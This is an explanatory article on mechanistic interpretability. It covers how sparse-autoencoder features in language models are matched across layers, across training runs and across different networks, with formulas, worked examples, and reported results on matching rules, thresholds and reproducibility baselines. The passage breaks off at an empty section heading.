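# Tracking features across the layers of a neural network and across different networks

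## Why the same concept appears under different labels in every layer and model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers studying language models often break the numbers that a network produces while processing a text into parts that a person can name, such as one for French or one for legal citations. They call these parts features. The usual tool for finding features, the sparse autoencoder, works on one layer of one network at a time, and every run produces its own numbered list. A network with 26 layers therefore has 26 lists, and a second network has another set. Entry 4,012 in one list and entry 877 in another may both stand for French, but the lists do not show that they match. Feature matching, or feature tracking, is the attempt to find these matches.

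### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector. Most current language models are transformers: stacks of layers in which each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The vector's value at a given point is an activation. The running vector that every layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer ℓ as two additions:

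$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attn is the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and MLP is a small network that acts on each token separately. The equations omit some rescaling steps. Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so whatever layer 3 wrote is still part of the sum at layer 20 unless something in between cancelled it. So one feature may well stay in the stream for many layers, and a tool that analyzes each layer separately will then find it many times.

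The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why using word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. If we apply a random invertible linear transformation to the embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that read them, the model computes exactly what it did before, although every coordinate has changed. There is therefore no reason to expect two separately trained networks to use the same coordinates, even if they represent exactly the same things.

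### Superposition

The choice of coordinates matters inside an MLP block, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. These coordinates are the neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes interpretability much harder than it would be if each neuron stood for one concept. For example, one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*).

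The leading explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. An activation is then a weighted sum of directions,

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

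where $f_i$ is the strength of feature i on this input and $w_i$ is its direction. The cost is interference. A readout along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that happens to be present.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones, each along its own axis, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and a nonlinear step can filter out the little interference that remains.

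How much of a feature can be recovered from a layer depends on the readout method. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider two sparse features that share a single dimension. Any linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, while a simple nonlinear one recovers nearly everything as the features become rarer. More generally, for a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow almost with the square of the number active on the same input. Methods that exploit sparsity can work with a width that grows only roughly in proportion to that number. This is why the field's tools are nonlinear and have sparsity built in.

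Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to a mix of features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and that the extraction tools can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition. A list of sensible-looking features is therefore weak evidence about how the network stores them.

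### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned list. This list is called the dictionary, and the number of entries is its width. Each entry is a latent, which has an activation value on every input and a fixed decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model in 2023, as did Cunningham and colleagues independently in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Many papers call latents "features", but Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use "latent" for a component the SAE has learned and "feature" for a property of the network that latents may capture, well or badly.

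In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes the latents' activation values from the activation x, and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

$W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent i, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

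$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

averaged over a great many activations. The left-hand term punishes bad reconstruction. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, punishes activity, so that most latents stay at zero on most inputs, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. Each $d_i$ has length one. Without that rule the SAE could dodge the penalty by making the activation values tiny and the directions long. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 entries wide.

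In a toy example with invented numbers, activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three latents, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$. The encoder uses the same three vectors as its rows, all offsets are zero, and λ = 0.1. The network contains three features along these directions, and only feature 2 is present, at strength 2, so x = (−1.2, 1.6). The encoder's dot products are −1.2, 2.0 and −0.56, ReLU turns these into (0, 2, 0), and the decoder reconstructs x exactly. The loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

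If feature 1 is present at strength 2 and feature 2 at strength 1, the activation is (1.4, 0.8). The dot products are 1.4, −0.2 and −1.48, so the SAE outputs 1.4 for latent 1 and zero for the rest. Because of interference between the features, it misses feature 2 and underestimates feature 1, with a squared error of 0.64. Real dictionaries have far more dimensions and less interference, but the example shows why a latent can miss the feature it is supposed to track.

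The L1 penalty shrinks activation values even in the easy case. If latent 2 took the value 1.95 instead of 2, the squared error would rise by 0.0025 while the penalty fell by 0.005, so training favors the wrong value. This shrinkage is one reason for the later variants, which change the rule that turns the encoder's raw output $a_i$ (the number before ReLU) into the activation value $f_i$. Barez and colleagues give the rules as follows.

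| Variant | Rule for the activation value | Source of sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $a_i$ if positive, otherwise 0 | L1 penalty |
| TopK | $a_i$ if it is among the k largest on this input, otherwise 0 | the fixed number k |
| BatchTopK | $a_i$ if it is among the B × k largest in a batch of B inputs, otherwise 0 | an average of k per input |
| JumpReLU | $a_i$ if it exceeds a threshold $\tau_i$ learned for that latent, otherwise 0 | the learned thresholds |

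BatchTopK lets a complicated input use more than k latents and a simple one fewer. After training, a single global threshold replaces the batch rule, so the result for one input doesn't depend on the others in its batch. The choice of SAE variant also affects comparisons between networks. Gemma Scope, the open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU, and Llama Scope, its counterpart for Llama 3.1 8B, uses TopK, so differences between the two collections can come from the extraction rules as well as the networks.

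### Why a latent's number means nothing outside its own dictionary

The loss does not depend on the order of the latents. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) show that applying the same permutation to the encoder's weights, the encoder's offsets and the decoder's directions leaves the reconstruction identical on every input. In the toy case, swapping latents 2 and 3 changes the code from (0, 2, 0) to (0, 0, 2) but does not change the reconstruction. For their smallest dictionary, with 16,384 latents, the number of equivalent orderings has about 62,000 digits. The ordering a training run arrives at depends on its random starting point.

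Latents can be sorted afterwards. Peter and Søgaard order them by mean squared activation, so that a user can shorten the list and keep the latents that matter most for reconstruction. But a latent's rank doesn't identify its feature any more than its number does, since the same feature may matter more at one layer than at the next.

So latent 4,012 at layer 10 is unrelated to latent 4,012 at layer 11. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) checked this in *Mechanistic Permutability* by comparing the parameters of SAEs from neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. When they paired latents by number, the mean squared error between their parameters was high for every type of parameter they compared.

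The dictionaries differ in which latents they contain, not just in the order they list them, so reordering is not enough to match them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that even changing the random seed changes which latents an SAE learns. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that a wider dictionary contains latents for things that a narrower one misses, and may also replace one broad latent with several narrow ones. A latent can therefore have no counterpart in another dictionary, or several, even when the underlying network is the same.

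Features are even harder to compare across networks than across layers. Within one network, neighbouring layers share a common space through the residual stream, so comparing the directions of their decoder vectors is at least meaningful. Separately trained networks have unrelated coordinates, and their vectors may not even have the same number of dimensions. Any comparison must instead rely on something like which inputs activate each latent, or on a learned translation between the two spaces.

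### What depends on the answers

Researchers ask whether a feature persists as the activation passes through the layers, whether features merge or split along the way, and whether separately trained networks have the same features. These questions are about the network, but researchers can only study them through latents.

The most practical reason to match features across layers and models is to save labelling work. Latents come out of training without names, so a person, or more often another language model, has to look at the inputs that activate each one and write a description. Balagansky and colleagues, for example, used descriptions of Gemma 2 latents that GPT-4o had written, taken from the public catalogue Neuronpedia. If a feature persists over ten layers, one description could serve for all ten, and if it recurs in another network, the description could be reused there too. Without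 a correspondence, every new dictionary has to be labelled from scratch.

Duplicate features also clutter circuit diagrams. A circuit is a graph of the parts of a network that together produce some behaviour, with arrows for the flow of information. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) give a hypothetical example in which features 1 and 2 are present at five successive layers, and the network combines them into a feature 3 that is present at the last three. A separate SAE at each layer yields 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 nodes, and most of the arrows show a feature causing itself one layer later. Merging the duplicates leaves a simple graph with three nodes. Lindsey and colleagues caution that this merged diagram probably differs from the network's actual layer-by-layer causal process. A persistent feature may depend on some layer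 actively relaying it, and a diagram with one node for the feature hides that step.

The remaining question is whether features are model-intrinsic, meaning that they belong to the network itself and any adequate extraction method would find them at the same level of detail. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. They stayed agnostic but thought that similar features in different networks suggested some existence beyond the individual model. Elhage and colleagues had gone further with a working definition of a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to. Under that definition, recurrence across networks is part of what makes something a feature, so a latent found in only one network is suspect.

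Good scores for a single dictionary cannot settle this question. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Agreement between dictionaries is a harder test, but the result depends largely on what has to agree. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where networks converge on similar algorithms, from strong universality, where their internal representations converge. They consider the strong claim less well supported.

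### Earlier work

Researchers studied these questions before SAEs existed. In 2015 Li and colleagues studied whether separate networks learn neurons with similar behaviour, which they called convergent learning. In 2020 Olah and colleagues gave preliminary examples of neurons that recur across vision models, including curve detectors. Both worked with single neurons, which rarely correspond to clean features in language models. In 2021 Yun and colleagues fitted one dictionary to all the residual-stream layers of a transformer. Lindsey and colleagues believe this was the first work to follow features across layers without choosing them in advance. Yun and colleagues' dictionary treats a feature as the same at two layers if it has the same direction at both. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder lets the direction change and matches features by whether they are active on the same inputs. A feature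 that stays active on the same inputs but changes direction between layers therefore counts as one feature in the crosscoder and several in the dictionary.

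## Choosing what counts as the same feature

Yun et al. and Lindsey et al. define "the same feature" differently, so their methods can count different numbers of features in the same network. Researchers who match two dictionaries must first choose a definition. They compare latents by direction, by the inputs that activate them, by written description, or by causal effect on the rest of the network. They also need a rule for pairing latents based on their similarity scores and a threshold for deciding which pairs count.

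### Same direction

The cheapest score is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions:

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d'_j \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two latents' directions is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It can be calculated from the dictionaries' weights alone, without running the network on any text. Two dictionaries of 16,384 latents each form about 268 million pairs, and a single matrix multiplication can compute the similarity of every pair.

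The same formula works for encoder vectors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose matched latents once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. The two cosines were strongly correlated, and when the two matchings chose different partners for a latent, both cosines were usually low. Disagreement between the two matchings is therefore a sign of a bad match, and it takes little compute to check.

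Cosine similarity is only meaningful between vectors in the same space, so it cannot compare latents from separately trained networks, even ones of equal width. Even within one network, it may become less reliable as the layers get farther apart. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) argue in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* that SAEs at distant layers learn to reconstruct very different sets of activations, so their decoder directions are a poor basis for matching.

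Cosine similarity can miss real matches, for example when a feature's direction changes rapidly across layers, as it does for some latents in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder. It can also produce false matches, because two SAEs can learn similar latents that don't correspond to any real feature. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares latents from two SAEs with each other and with the input features they should recover. Latents that resembled their counterpart in the other SAE also tended to resemble an input feature (correlation 0.625), but one cluster of latents was very similar across the SAEs and unlike any input feature.

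### Same inputs

The alternative is to run the same text through both networks, record every latent's activation value on each of N tokens, and compute the Pearson correlation:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{(v_{i,t} - \mu_i)(v'_{j,t} - \mu'_j)}{\sigma_i\, \sigma'_j}$$

Here $v_{i,t}$ is the activation value of latent i on token t, and μ and σ are each latent's mean and standard deviation. The correlation doesn't depend on either network's coordinates, so it can be used to compare networks with different widths and architectures. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used it to compare Pythia-160M, a small transformer, with a model of similar size built on Mamba, an architecture without attention. For each Pythia latent, they computed the correlation with every Mamba latent over a million tokens and kept the highest. They used 12 SAEs for Pythia and 24 for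 Mamba, each with 24,576 latents, which gives about 174 billion pairs.

Correlating features' activations across networks usually requires the networks to split text into the same tokens, because activation values are paired token by token. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares only models that share a tokenizer.

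Correlation favours simple features. When Wang and colleagues inspected their pairs by hand, the pairs with a correlation near 1 were mostly latents for a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Pairs with more complex meanings mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, even when they shared a theme, because the two latents responded most strongly to different examples of it. Suppose latents A and B are active on the same two tokens out of 1,000, A with values 4 and 1 and B with values 1 and 4. Their correlation is only 0.47.

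To account for complexity, Wang and colleagues compare each latent's score with the score it gets against a Pythia model trained from a different random seed. Complexity should lower both scores, so their difference is more informative than either score alone.

The choice of text can cause the opposite error, making different features look the same. If every four-digit number in the sample is a year, a latent for years and a latent for four-digit numbers will have a correlation near 1. Text that includes other four-digit numbers would distinguish them.

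Matching features by direction and matching them by inputs can give different results, even between closely related models. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. Almost all the latents that the two models shared had closely aligned decoder directions, but for a few thousand the alignment was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way, though they did not investigate further. Each of these latents counts as one feature if we match by inputs, but as two if we match by direction. Both answers are valid, and which one matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to reuse a written label cares about the inputs, while changing a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to its activations requires the right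 direction for that model.

### Same description

A language model can also compare latents by meaning. Cao and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the tokens that activate each latent in a pair and had it caption the two latents separately. They then asked it to rate the captions as "similar" (3 points), "maybe" (2) or "different" (1). This method doesn't require the latents to share a space or a tokenizer. But it takes several calls to a large model for each pair, so Cao and colleagues judged samples of 100 pairs rather than searching whole dictionaries. The ratings also fluctuated, so they repeated each evaluation five times.

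Captions are often too coarse to distinguish similar latents. Cao and colleagues examined latents in Gemma 2 2B that respond to sums such as "5 + 3 =". One latent might be active only when the first number is 5, but the caption "addition" would also fit many neighbouring latents. Plotting each latent's activation over all 100 sums of two digits shows how they differ.

Captions can also be wrong. Paulo and Belrose show a pair of latents with cosine similarity 0.27, one captioned as words from formal and legal language and the other as punctuation or short connecting words. The second caption scored only 0.46 on a test of whether it predicts when its latent is active, where guessing would score about 0.5, so the difference between the captions is poor evidence that the latents mean different things. Paulo and Belrose chose low-cosine pairs in which one caption scored well and the other badly,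 to show that a well-described latent can lack a close match.

### Same causal role

Two latents have the same causal role if one can stand in for the other without changing what the network does. Cao and colleagues tested this by substitution. They replaced a latent with its supposed match in the SAE's reconstruction of a layer, put the result back into the network, and measured the error in next-token prediction. They also measured how much of the original activation x the altered reconstruction $\hat{x}$ still captured:

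$$\mathrm{VE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

Substitution only works where a latent from one dictionary can sensibly be used in the other's reconstruction, and measuring the prediction error takes extra runs of the network. The test is also insensitive to match quality. When Cao and colleagues compared four matching methods on layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the share of matches that the language model rated as similar ranged from 8.6% to 68.2%, while VE ranged only from 0.9863 to 0.9867. Presumably most of the replaced latents contributed too little to the reconstruction for a wrong substitute to lower VE noticeably.

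A more demanding comparison uses attribution graphs, which are circuit diagrams whose arrows are labeled with estimates of how strongly one part influences another. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) matches latents from different SAE runs by direction and tests how well the matches reproduce the graph. A perfect reproduction scores 1, and predicting no influence anywhere scores 0. One-to-one matching scored 0.221, and matching each latent to its nearest counterpart scored 0.246. At least in this experiment, latents matched by direction kept little of their causal role. The paper also tries building each latent from a combination of several latents in the other dictionary, which one-to-one matching rules out.

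### From scores to pairs

Suppose one dictionary contains latents A1 and A2, another contains B1 and B2, and their cosines are as follows.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent with its highest-scoring partner. If the search starts from the A latents, A1 and A2 are both matched to B1, and B2 is left over. The method is therefore many-to-one, and its result depends on which side the search starts from. Starting from the B latents matches both B1 and B2 to A1 and leaves A2 over.

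One-to-one assignment allows each latent only one partner and maximises the total score. It looks for the permutation π with the largest value of

$$\sum_i s_{i,\pi(i)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of pair (i, j). Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65, so the second assignment wins, even though A1 loses its closest counterpart. Two latents have only two possible assignments, but a full dictionary has far too many to try one by one. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, in a time that grows at worst with the cube of the dictionary's width.

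*Semantic Convergence* (2025) uses a simpler, greedy version, which repeatedly takes the highest-scoring pair still available. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), a search for common units in image models, keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's nearest neighbour. The four rules give four different answers for the same four numbers:

| Rule | Partner of A1 | Partner of A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | B1 | B1 |
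| Best one-to-one assignment | B2 | B1 |
| Greedy one-to-one | B1 | B2 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | B1 | none |

If the dictionaries hold the same latents in a different order, every latent has exactly one counterpart, so one-to-one assignment is the natural rule. If B1 is a broad latent that covers both A1 and A2, nearest-neighbour matching is more accurate because it can match both to B1, while one-to-one assignment can match only one of them.

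Before SAEs, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching for the units of image networks in *Convergent Learning*. For SAEs trained on the same layer, the choice seems to matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used nearest neighbours because they take much less computation. Switching to the Hungarian algorithm gave almost the same set of matched latents, with 97.8% of the latents matched by either method matched by both. Paulo and Belrose also found that the share of matched latents hardly changed. These results may not hold for dictionaries of different widths, where several latents are more likely to have the same best match.

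Nearest-neighbour scores can also make a wide enough network look similar to any other network. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example with two networks, X and Y, of three units each and a third, Z, of six. X and Y have nothing in common, but every unit in either has a perfect match in Z. The average nearest-neighbour score is therefore 0 between X and Y, but 1 between X and Z and between Y and Z.

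Khosla and Williams' solution is soft matching, which lets a unit divide its weight among several partners. With N units on one side and N′ on the other, it computes

$$\max_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, s_{ij} \quad \text{where} \quad P_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N'}$$

This is an optimal transport problem. Each unit on one side sends out 1/N of the total weight, each unit on the other side receives 1/N′, and P specifies how much weight goes from each unit to each other unit. Because every unit of Z must receive its share, half of Z can no longer go unmatched, and the score between X and Z falls to 0.5. When both sides have the same number of units, the best plan is a one-to-one assignment.

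In the example with A1 and A2, suppose the second dictionary also contains B3, which has cosines of 0.20 with A1 and 0.70 with A2. A1 and A2 each have 1/2 to send, and each of the three B latents must receive 1/3. The best plan sends 1/3 from A1 to B2, 1/3 from A2 to B3, and the remaining 1/6 from each to B1, for a total score of 0.79.

Khosla and Williams designed the method for neurons. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) applies matching scores of this kind to SAE latents. It argues that two networks may represent the same features but mix them differently across their neurons, and that comparing neurons then underestimates how similar the networks are. In toy models, replacing the neurons with latents typically raised the scores.

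Cao and colleagues use optimal transport at an earlier stage, to compute the score for a single pair of latents. They take the K tokens on which each latent is most active, represent every token by its activation vector at one common layer, and weight it by the latent's activation value. The distance between the latents is the smallest total cost of moving one weighted set of vectors onto the other:

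$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, c(z_p, z_q)$$

where $z_p$ and $z_q$ are token vectors, c is the cost of moving between them, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved. Two latents can be close without sharing a single token, as long as their tokens have similar vectors. That avoids correlation's difficulty with latents that prefer different examples of one theme.

### Where to set the threshold

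One-to-one assignment and soft matching find a place for every latent, including those with no real counterpart, and nearest-neighbour matching always returns something too. Researchers therefore discard pairs below a threshold τ and report the share that remains. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, call this the shared feature ratio:

$$\mathrm{SFR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of latents whose match scores at least } \tau}{\text{number of latents in the dictionary}}$$

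They set τ at 0.7 for decoder cosines. Paulo and Belrose also use 0.7, but apply it to both encoder and decoder cosines and require both matchings to give a feature the same partner. The two definitions can give different shares of matching features for the same pair of dictionaries.

The definition of a match can decide a study's conclusion. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained two BatchTopK SAEs on activations from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, one using 5 million tokens of text and the other 500 million. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% of latents also reached 0.7 on both cosines. The average decoder cosine of the matched pairs was 0.454, so a threshold of 0.4 would accept many pairs that 0.7 excludes.

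Some evidence suggests that 0.4 is too lenient. Ghosh and colleagues print example pairs from another SAE type trained on the same layer. In a pair with a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responds to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair between 0.8 and 1.0, both latents respond to comparative adjectives and adverbs. These are single examples, though, and they rely on automatic captions.

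A threshold is easier to defend when the scores fall into two separate groups, because any value in the gap gives roughly the same share of features counted as matched. Paulo and Belrose found two such groups, one of close matches and one of latents whose assigned partners were largely unrelated to them. Without a gap, it makes more sense to report the share at several thresholds.

The effect of the threshold also depends on the matching rule. In the original example with two latents on each side, nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching both give two matches at 0.7. At 0.88, nearest-neighbour matching gives one match and one-to-one gives none. A threshold chosen for cosine similarity also can't be reused for correlation, since a correlation of 0.7 would be mediocre for a single-token latent and high for a complex one.

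Filters have a similar effect. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs of latents that responded most strongly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept only pairs that shared at least one keyword among their top five tokens. This raised their similarity scores considerably, but the scores cover only the selected part of each dictionary, and a reader needs to know how large that part is.

### How well the best candidate scores by chance

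A latent's best match is the highest-scoring of tens of thousands of candidates, so its score will be well above average even if every candidate is irrelevant. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, while the best of 24,576 random candidates reaches about 0.15, which is still far below 0.7. However, learned directions are not spread evenly through the space, so the real chance level is probably higher.

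Correlation is more vulnerable to chance matches, especially for rare latents. Suppose a Pythia latent and all 589,824 Mamba latents in Wang and colleagues' comparison are each active on two tokens out of a million, at random positions and with equal strength. On average, more than two of the Mamba latents will share one token with the Pythia latent by chance, and one shared token is enough for a correlation of 0.5. Real latents vary widely in how often they are active, so each needs its own estimate of the correlation expected by chance.

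Shuffling provides a threshold for deciding whether two latents match. The researcher scrambles the order of the tokens in one network's records, so that every latent keeps its activation values but they no longer line up with the other network's text. The researcher then recomputes all the correlations and finds the best candidate for each latent again. Repeating this many times shows how high the best score goes when there is no real correspondence, and a match counts only if its score is higher than, say, 99% of the shuffled results. Some latents stay active over whole passages, so it is safer to shuffle whole documents than single tokens.

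Every repetition has to include the search for the best candidate, because a randomly chosen pair of latents has a correlation near zero and almost any best match looks strong by comparison. Lan and colleagues use random pairs as a baseline for a different test. They pair latents by activation, then test whether the decoder directions of the paired latents have a similar arrangement in both models, for example whether latents that are close together in one are also close together in the other. This baseline gives the score to expect if the pairing carries no information about that arrangement, but it doesn't measure how many of the individual pairs are real.

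Shuffling the text removes everything two networks have in common, so a shuffled baseline is fairly easy to beat. Khosla and Williams used a stricter control for neurons, gradually rotating one network's coordinates towards a random orientation. This mixes the individual units but preserves all the distances between activation vectors. The soft-matching score between separately trained image networks fell steadily as the rotation increased. Since the overall geometry had not changed, some of the original match must have come from the units themselves.

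## Measuring how well a dictionary matches a retrained copy of itself

Shuffling the text shows how many matches two dictionaries would have by chance. To interpret a match rate, we also need to know how many they have when both are trained on the same layer of the same network. Researchers measure this by training an SAE twice on the same activations, changing only the random seed, and matching the latents of the two SAEs. The share of latents that match is the reseed baseline. If most latents have no match even here, a missing match at another layer or in another model is weak evidence that the layers or models differ.

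Suppose two SAEs trained on model A with different seeds match on 30% of their latents, and 25% of the latents from model A have a match in model B under the same criterion and threshold. The cross-model rate is then 25/30, or 83%, of what we could expect if model B were an exact copy of model A.

This calculation only works if the baseline is measured the same way as the comparison. The dictionaries need the same width, SAE type and amount of training. The score must also be the same, so a study that matches latents across models by correlation needs a baseline computed by correlation, even though decoder cosines are available within model A. Model B has its own baseline, which may be quite different. One pair of runs gives only a rough estimate of the baseline. If several pairs gave baselines between 28% and 32%, the 83% could be anything from 78% to 89%.

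### How much two runs agree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then matched the latents one-to-one, using encoder and decoder weights separately. Only 42% of the latents had the same partner in both matchings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

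Paulo and Belrose also varied the training settings on Pythia-160M. Agreement fell with wider dictionaries and, in TopK SAEs, with more active latents per input, and it rose with longer training. It was fairly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had reported that over 90% of latents were shared between seeds on GPT-2, but they used narrower dictionaries and ReLU SAEs. Since the Llama SAEs were much wider than the Pythia ones, the drop from 42% to 30% doesn't show that larger language models have less reproducible features.

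Very small dictionaries can match their retrained copies almost completely. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with only 15 latents to sort the steps in a model's written reasoning into categories. Its inputs were activations averaged over each sentence, from layer 16 of Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning. They trained the SAE five times with different seeds and compared all ten pairs. On average, 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) matched with a cosine above 0.7, and the mean cosine was 0.886.

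This supports the 15 categories as a summary of that layer, but we can infer little from it about dictionaries with thousands of latents. Venhoff and colleagues chose a small dictionary so that its latents would capture the main differences between sentences and leave out incidental linguistic detail. A large dictionary has to represent much of that detail, and there may be many equally good ways to divide it up.

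The starting weights also matter when researchers use SAEs that someone else has trained. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. They therefore suspect that the good matches Balagansky and colleagues found between neighbouring layers depend partly on the shared seed. A baseline from SAEs with different seeds would be too low for comparing SAEs that share one, and the ratio in the invented example could exceed 100%.

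### Which latents reappear

A single match rate doesn't show which latents are reproducible. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. They took one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other 95. The reappearance rate of latent i is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

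where N = 95, $d_j^{(k)}$ is a decoder direction in run k, and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

On average, about 75% of the latents matched between a pair of runs. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two numbers come from different networks and dictionary widths. The criterion used for the 75% figure is also looser, since it ignores the encoder and allows several latents to match the same latent in the other run.

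Gerasimov and colleagues then compared the stability and explained variance (VE) of several types of SAE on the same layer.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

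The most stable dictionary is also the least accurate, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose an SAE. In the main TopK setting, more training reduced the unstable share of features, but this levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens, though the stable share was still rising slowly.

The baseline also varies widely between layers and widths, so comparing two layers requires a baseline for each. With 16,384 latents, 21.9% were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3.1% at layer 10. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the unstable share from 6.2% to 46.8%. The same change at layer 4 of GPT-2 lowered it from 21.9% to 8.8%, so Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider dictionaries agree less doesn't hold everywhere.

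### What stable and unstable latents represent

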